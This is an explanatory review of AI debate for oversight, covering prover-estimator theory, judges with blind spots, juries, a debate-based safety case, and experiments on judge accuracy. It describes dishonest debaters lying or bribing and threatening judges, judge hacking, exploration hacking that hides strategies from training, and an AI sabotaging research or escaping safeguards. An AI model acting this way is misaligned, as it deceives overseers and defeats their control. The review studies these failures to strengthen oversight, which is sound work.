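- **A dishonest prover loses on average.** For any strategy Alice chooses, some estimator can keep her from profiting by lying, with computing power comparable to hers. This holds even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

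The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice can still get away with a few lies. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, which means training has to find the right reply to whatever she does. The upper limit on Bob's extra work grows more than eightfold with each additional claim in a round, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice makes a handful of claims at a time.

### What makes an argument stable?

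An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors in the parts are related. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose Alice says that a drug works because most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of those, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong.

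If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one bad study is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. A 1% doubt about each study could become a 50% doubt about the conclusion if no two studies are wrong at the same time. A 50-step argument is just as fragile if every step must hold, as in most mathematical proofs.

Alice can lose with a correct but unstable argument, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this errs on the side of safety, and that stability is needed "only for usefulness, not safety". That is reasonable when Alice wants permission to run a program, but less reassuring when she is trying to warn people that a program is dangerous and her only argument is unstable.

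The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because the definition of stability used probabilities that depended on the other claims. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

In October 2026, they and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. As Li and colleagues describe it, Bob first checks how sensitive Alice's argument is, and she loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random, giving more weight to the claims that matter most, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice falsely says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one even if he knows nothing about the studies.

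The chance of catching a lie falls with every further round. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and about 3,000 repeats would catch it 95% of the time. By comparison, checking everything at 99 claims per round would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than its predecessor, because they hold for each question separately and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if its only access to human judgement is asking questions and seeing the answers. Handling more delicate arguments would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements.

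Good incentives don't guarantee that an AI system will learn from them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover–estimator game about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The models had one to eight billion parameters and couldn't break down an argument competently, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much stronger model would learn.

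### Judges with blind spots

All these protocols end with a human judgement, and they can fail if that judgement is wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a judge answers 95% of simple engineering questions correctly but always misjudges welds, which make up the other 5%. The judge would be wrong on one random question in twenty, but the debaters help choose the final question. A dishonest debater who can steer every debate towards welds will win every time, and training will reward this strategy, which researchers call *judge hacking*.

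A debater might also use tactics unrelated to the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions bribing or threatening the judge. The debater needn't be able to follow through, as long as the judge believes the offer or threat.

People don't easily notice when an argument exploits a bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's case contained a cognitive bias, and 121 of 196 judges (62%) chose that side. Only 30% correctly identified the biased debater afterwards. Only 13 judges alluded to a bias in their explanations, and they chose the biased side about as often as those who didn't. The 19 who pointed out some other flaw in the reasoning chose it less often (47%).

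Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, discussed a possible defence in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). If researchers know where people go wrong, they may be able to correct for it. This is harder if they know that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but not which ones. For that case, Irving suggests letting Bob change some of the judge's answers, so that Alice has to find an argument that survives those mistakes wherever they are. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and Bob can overturn five judgements. Her claim survives if 66 studies support the drug, because 61 are still a majority, but it fails if only 50 do. Like the stability condition, this defence excludes correct arguments that depend on every part being right.

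Another possible defence is a jury. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue, in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Diversity matters more than numbers. If one juror misjudges welds, another concrete and a third traffic loads, only one juror errs on any topic, so the majority is always right. If two of the three misjudge welds, the dishonest debater can still win every time, and adding a hundred jurors with the same blind spot would not help.

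This is a stricter requirement than being right on average. If three jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. That is clearly better when questions are chosen at random, but a debater who can find the questions the majority gets wrong will aim for them.

AI juries may not achieve even the average improvement. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-model juries on whether answers were correct, and the best was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single model. The models mostly made the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models, which were better judges. At a correlation of 0.95, seven jurors reduce random error about as much as 1.04 independent ones, and at 0.7 about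 as much as 1.35. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either, so jurors from different makers may still share mistakes, and developers would have to check for these directly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a proposal by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of competence.

### What a developer would still have to show

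A *safety case* sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains it through debate to be honest, and has to defend four claims:

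| Claim | What debate theory contributes |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the system close to the best possible play | Very little |
| A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely | Most of the argument, if its assumptions hold |
| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | A way to keep training it, but no guarantee that training keeps up |
| The system can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate | Nothing |

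Even the second claim depends on assumptions that mathematics can't prove. People's judgements must be good enough on the questions that reach them, and most of the questions that matter must have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues had the prover–estimator protocol in mind, and wrote before anyone had found the mistake in its main theorem.

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, where the system avoids certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good objection, to keep it hidden from people. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her rewards hardly fall, she probably wasn't avoiding good strategies. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking.

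For the third claim, the developer would keep training the system on debates about its current work, because a system that was honest about last year's questions might not be honest about new ones.

The fourth claim depends on where the system works. In the sketch, one copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the data centre. Suppose the system gives 10,000 answers and 1% are wrong. The company could probably cope with a hundred false results, though they would waste time and money. But if any one of them could help the system escape or disable its safeguards, a 1% error rate would be far too high. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet.

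## Do judges answer more accurately after an AI debate?

Judges are usually more accurate after a debate when the debaters can show them evidence they couldn't otherwise see. When judges can already see everything the debaters can, the results are mixed, even if the debaters are more capable than the judges.

Researchers say there is an *information gap* when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a story only the debaters have read. Debaters can also have an advantage without an information gap. For example, everyone may see the same programming problem, but the debaters are better programmers. Both situations matter for supervising AI, because a supervisor may not have time to read everything the AI has read, or may have all the documents and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

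All the experiments below use questions with known answers. With one exception, nobody had trained the debaters on the results of their debates.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

Most experiments with an information gap use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers usually pick its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long, because judges can't answer questions about an invented plot from general knowledge. The judge chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a random guess is right half the time.

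The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers to questions about them. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had the story and 90 seconds per question, enough time to look up a quotation but not to read the whole text. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw the quotations, and for the rest they saw the arguments too. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help.

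The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish and colleagues thought this might explain the result and added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used stronger debaters and gave everyone more time. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges saw only short quotations from the story, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. In the consultancy comparison, one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and had twice as much space per round as a debater.

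Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies, where a single consultant argued for an answer without an opponent. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the consultant hid the decisive passage, which an opponent could have quoted, and the judge failed to draw it out.

Judges also decided when to stop. Their score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they asked for. Confident mistakes therefore lowered the score sharply. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so by this measure listening to a human consultant was worse, on average, than answering 50% immediately.

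The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already used. It also lied badly, which made consultancy easy to judge. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

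### Better AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the judge read at most 900 words in either procedure.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
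|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so comparisons with it are less exact. An AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Debate therefore recovered more than half of the accuracy the AI judge lost by not reading the story.

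Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters made judges less accurate. They ranked 20 AI debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

A likely reason is that the story contains more good evidence for the right answer, so a better search for persuasive material helps the correct debater more. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer also benefits from a better search, and no opponent quotes the passages it leaves out. An AI without an opponent misled people in the same way in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

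Few judges in these experiments had a view of the answer beforehand. Judges with firm beliefs are a harder test, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19, where judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

### How much do the quotations explain?

In these experiments, a program checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, and judges know which ones passed. Debaters can therefore leave out passages but can't forge them, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

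Khan and colleagues had AI debaters use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because they gave the debater with the wrong answer more ways to persuade. Of the 16 human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide.

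Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The AI judge did best after one or two rounds, and human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the one study in which researchers had trained the debaters, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the judge gained little from rebuttals or the models weren't good at writing them.

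The opponent still helped, mainly by finding evidence, as the residents' group did in the bridge example. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than their debaters did, yet judges answered less accurately with the consultants. A consultant with the wrong answer chose quotations that supported it, and judges needed someone else to show them the evidence against it.

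The results are therefore most relevant to disputes over records that someone can check, such as contracts, medical notes or a computer's activity log. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

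### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues had already tried debate without an information gap, and it mostly failed. On nine of ten sets of questions, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Claude 2, a weaker judge, was no more accurate with GPT-4's debates than without them. This was partly because a debater with the wrong answer often conceded or couldn't make a plausible case for it. The judge could also ignore the debate and use its own knowledge.

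Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had an information gap. Five had none and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth used images that both the debaters and the judges could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged.

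On the tasks with an information gap, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but each judge did better still when it could read the article itself. Without a gap, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The comparison with answering alone, on the five text tasks, depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
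| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative. The weakest judge may have been unable to follow the debates, and the strongest was no weaker than the debaters it was supposed to oversee. Of the two middle judges, one showed a small gain and the other's result was unclear, which is weak evidence for debate.

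The researchers also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often pointed out the exact flaw in the opponent's reasoning. Exposing a lie wins the debate only if the judge recognises that it has been exposed. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges on debates, since models get far more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates.

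### A critic who is free to agree

The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a format in which the second debater may agree with the first. A *proposer* solves a problem and defends its solution, and a *critic* then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither procedure forces the proposer or the critic to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

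The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. For example, if 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it identifies none of the incorrect ones.

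*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary that the same researchers updated in June 2026, gives these scores:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
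| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, whose critics were better than they were at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It made no clear difference to the other two judges, who were about as good at this as their critics and so had little to learn from them.

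The first three judges usually worked through the solution themselves before deciding. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Both unsuccessful pairs had an unhelpful critic and a judge that checked less, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

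Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Anyone who only needs a verdict could therefore ask for just one criticism. Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones found that further rounds let a judge settle harder questions, although they do in the 2018 theory.

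The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions and on which model was the judge. In the large Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 14 points (a point is 0.01 of macro-F1). Simpler instructions for the judge cut this gain to about 7 points. Using the larger Qwen model as the judge cut it to about 3, because that judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate.

### Is the judge just copying the critic?

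In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics'. On code, the large Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly, its rate of correct verdicts) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the gain probably comes from judges accepting what the critic says.

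If so, a developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict without a judge. A developer who doesn't trust it would need to know what happens when the critic lies, and this experiment gave it no reason to. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments said the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds.

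The same commenter worried that debate was favoured by the use of macro-F1, which gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers. The researchers then reported ordinary accuracy. Debate had raised it by about 11 percentage points in both puzzle pairs and by 8 in the large Qwen pair on code, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the improvement.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

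In the Qwen experiment, debate helped less when the judge was nearly as good as the critic. Even so, debate may not become more useful as AI systems pull further ahead of the people who supervise them. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Elasky and colleagues also cite, Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how often a weaker system successfully oversees a stronger one in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but success fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

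Both findings can be true. Suppose a judge working alone gets 80% of easy questions right and 55% of hard ones, and debate raises these to 85% and 70%. Debate improves accuracy three times as much on the hard questions, but the judge is still wrong twice as often on them as on the easy ones. A judge may also be too weak to benefit at all, as Gemma 7B was in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Debate compared with what?

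The same debates can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. Here is an invented example with 100 two-answer questions, in which the judge gets 70 right after a debate:

| Procedure | Correct answers | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser defends an assigned answer, wrong half the time | 60 | 10 |
| The judge answers alone | 70 | 0 |
| An adviser defends the answer it believes | 78 | −8 |
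| The judge always accepts the adviser's answer | 80 | −10 |

In the first row, the judge is right on 45 of the 50 questions where the adviser defends the correct answer, but on only 15 of the 50 where it defends the wrong one. In the third row, the adviser believes the correct answer on 80 questions, and the judge accepts 72 of those answers and rejects 6 of the 20 wrong ones. A researcher who ran only the first comparison could truthfully report that debate beats consultancy by ten points, even though the judge is no more accurate with debate than alone.

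Elasky and colleagues found something similar when they added mathematics problems in their June update. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge who had the proposed solution but saw no arguments scored 0.750. The proposer's defence had made the judge approve more wrong solutions, and the critic only offset this effect.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, rewarding an AI for answers they approve of could teach it only to sound right. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time stands in for an AI trained that way. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. A clear advantage over judges answering alone would be stronger evidence for debate, but they didn't find one when judges had the same information as the debaters.

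People who question an AI and read its arguments for each answer can end up no more accurate than if they had simply accepted what it said. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

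But a supervisor who always accepts the AI's answer will never catch a mistake. In the invented example, the adviser believes the wrong answer on 20 questions. The judge catches 6 of these mistakes after hearing only the adviser. If debate is as accurate on these questions as on the others, the judge catches 14 after hearing both sides.

Kenton and colleagues found this pattern in cases where the AI would have chosen the answer itself. Judges noticed a wrong choice much more often in a debate than in a consultancy, but they were also somewhat less likely to accept a right one. Fabien Roger, who had proposed letting the consultant choose, commented on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that he saw this approach as a way to learn what a model believes, not as a way to catch its mistakes.

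The right comparison therefore depends on what the supervisor would otherwise do. A supervisor who trusts a more capable AI should compare the debate with accepting that AI's answer. A supervisor who suspects that the AI may be dishonest should count how many wrong answers the judge catches and how many right answers the judge rejects.

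## Can AI debate correct people who start with a false belief?

AI debate can correct some of these people. In the most direct test so far, about a third of the people who began with the wrong answer gave the right one after reading a debate between two AI systems. About a tenth of those who began with the right answer gave it up. Most debate experiments use judges who have no opinion beforehand, but two studies grouped judges by what they already believed.

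### Sceptics and COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges rated claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread" as true or false and gave their confidence. They then read three rounds of argument written by GPT-4o and answered again.

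Judges were right about 70% of the time after debate and 60% after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The two groups were about equally accurate after debate, so they must have scored roughly 55% and 65% after consultancy. Mainstream judges gained more from debate mainly because they had done badly with a single adviser. But the difference between the two gains could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and so could the sceptics' gain.

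A sceptic in this study was not necessarily wrong about a particular claim. Somebody who distrusts vaccines, for example, may have no opinion on how often people without symptoms spread the virus. The results therefore show that debate can work for people with unorthodox views, but provide less evidence on whether it corrects a specific false belief.

The comparison with consultancy is also flawed. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection may explain some of debate's ten-point lead.

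Debate made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, where judges heard only one adviser, scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have done better to say 50% every time. The starting scores were almost the same, so the judges picked for the debates don't seem to have known more about the claims, though they may have been better at weighing arguments.

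The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds people judging claims about climate change and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably smaller.

### Can an AI stand in for a sceptic?

The same researchers had GPT-4o stand in for each human judge by giving it a persona with that person's age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs. With a persona, GPT-4o was right after debate 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without one, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

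The researchers suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. But giving the model a persona did not make its verdicts closely match those of the person it was imitating. After debates, the model and the person agreed 66% of the time. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often, at 68%. Developers still have to ask real sceptics to find out how they would respond to a debate.

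### Who changed their mind?

Carro and colleagues published a more direct test in October 2026, with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and images of black holes. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

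Participants first chose between two general beliefs, for instance that people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. They then chose between the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three rounds of at most 100 words each, and participants chose again. Each debater also had to argue consistently with the matching general belief, so the one defending the false statement had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed.

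After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Converting the percentages into people shows where the difference came from:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Began right and switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Began wrong and switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
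| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of mistaken people as debate did. But the consultant argued for the false statement in some sessions and the true one in others, and people switched to the false statement about as readily as to the true one. In this experiment, having an opponent in the debate mainly helped by keeping people from giving up a correct answer. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale with consultancy, and from 58 to 68 with debate.

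Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44% after debate, a large gain but still below the 50% expected from guessing. If debate had merely unsettled people and left them guessing, this group's accuracy would also have moved towards 50%, but the accuracy of people who began with the true general belief would have fallen. Instead, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither group's change was statistically significant by itself.

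Participants did not hold these beliefs deeply: Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and average confidence at the start was only 58. People who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others. This difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if firm beliefs are harder to shift.

Judges who were confident after the debate were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion sessions, 61% of all judges were right at the end, compared with 75% of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more. These confident judges made up 28% of the total. Someone using the verdicts could rely on only the confident judges, but would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

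### Does the correction spread to related questions?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one statement helps people judge a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who learns that supersonic airliners flew in the 1970s should find it easier to believe that one crashed on a commercial flight in 2000. After reading a debate, another 89 people were right about the related statement 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original statements before the debate.

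Carro and colleagues say the benefit appears to transfer, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main experiment. The evidence for this is weak, because the plausible range for the transfer score, 49% to 67%, includes the score expected from guessing. The difference between the two experiments could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. A much larger sample might find full transfer or none.

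### Do panels help?

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 panels of three by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate but never met. Under simple majority voting, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, so that one person at 90 could outvote two at 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028). Weighting by confidence gave the best final result of any method, but it got only two more panels right than simple majority voting did (47 compared with 45).

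A panel's makeup affected its accuracy far more than the method of counting votes did. With confidence weighting, panels where most members started with the true general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for panels where most started with the false one. In a real dispute, nobody would know which kind of panel they had.

Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate. Accuracy was 63.0% before three to ten minutes of discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion helped far more with Moshman and Geil's card puzzle, where anyone could immediately check the right argument. People can't work out by talking whether the United States banned supersonic flights in the 1970s, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

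### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges got much less out of these debates. Many already knew the answers, as their scores before the debate show:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
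| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and the model did about as badly after consultancy as after debate.

The accuracy of the small models at the bottom of the table depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83% and 42%. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, which reveals this problem but doesn't fix it.

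To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers told the models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions also told each model to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the false answer may still have been following the instruction to hold the belief, so these figures are weak evidence about how a mistaken AI would respond.

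No panel method significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy, and using seven judges instead of three made no clear difference. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49% after the debate to 44% after the discussion. Judges in the minority usually gave in, whether or not they were right.

When a panel's judges were all copies of one model, minority judges told to hold the true belief gave up the correct answer more often than those told to hold the false belief adopted it. The rates were 26% and 18% in panels of three, and 17% and 9% in panels of seven. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, or that the models held more firmly to the false belief they were given. The difference within these panels could also be due to chance.

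The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from different companies, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. But the debate had first lowered their accuracy from 61% to 58%, so about half of the gain from discussion only made up for that drop. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the different models or the different personas helped.

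### When the experts disagree

Both studies used claims with an accepted answer. Carro and colleagues say they had little choice, because people's strongest beliefs are often about subjects with no agreed answer to score them against.

On a settled question, the side defending the true answer usually has more and better evidence. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers gave that side factual sources and the other side misinformation. The factual sources were easy to find, but the researchers often had to search unreliable websites for the misinformation. A judge who trusted whichever side cited more respectable sources could have done well without following the arguments. That method doesn't help when respected scientists support both sides, and it misleads the judge when the authorities are wrong. In a debate held in March 2020, for example, the wrong side could have cited the World Health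 Organization, which announced that month that COVID-19 was not airborne and later abandoned that position.

Even an "accepted" answer can be doubtful. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, and no specialists checked them. One of the general beliefs they counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A specialist might reject that if "organs" means full-sized, working ones. Carro and colleagues would have counted judges who disagreed for good reasons as mistaken.

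In a real controversy, both sides may also be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako studied debates in which neither AI defended a correct answer. The debates changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without any arguments, and 76% of those changes made the judge less accurate. When two advisers argued without answering each other, only 4.6% of verdicts changed. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

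Suppose a judge would be as accurate on an open dispute as on the COVID-19 claims, which is a generous assumption. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the verdict has a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Someone undecided between the two answers should then give the winning answer a 70% chance. Someone who gave it only a 20% chance before the debate should move to about 37%, and should still think it is probably wrong. Carro and colleagues' judges were 57.6% accurate, which gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.4.

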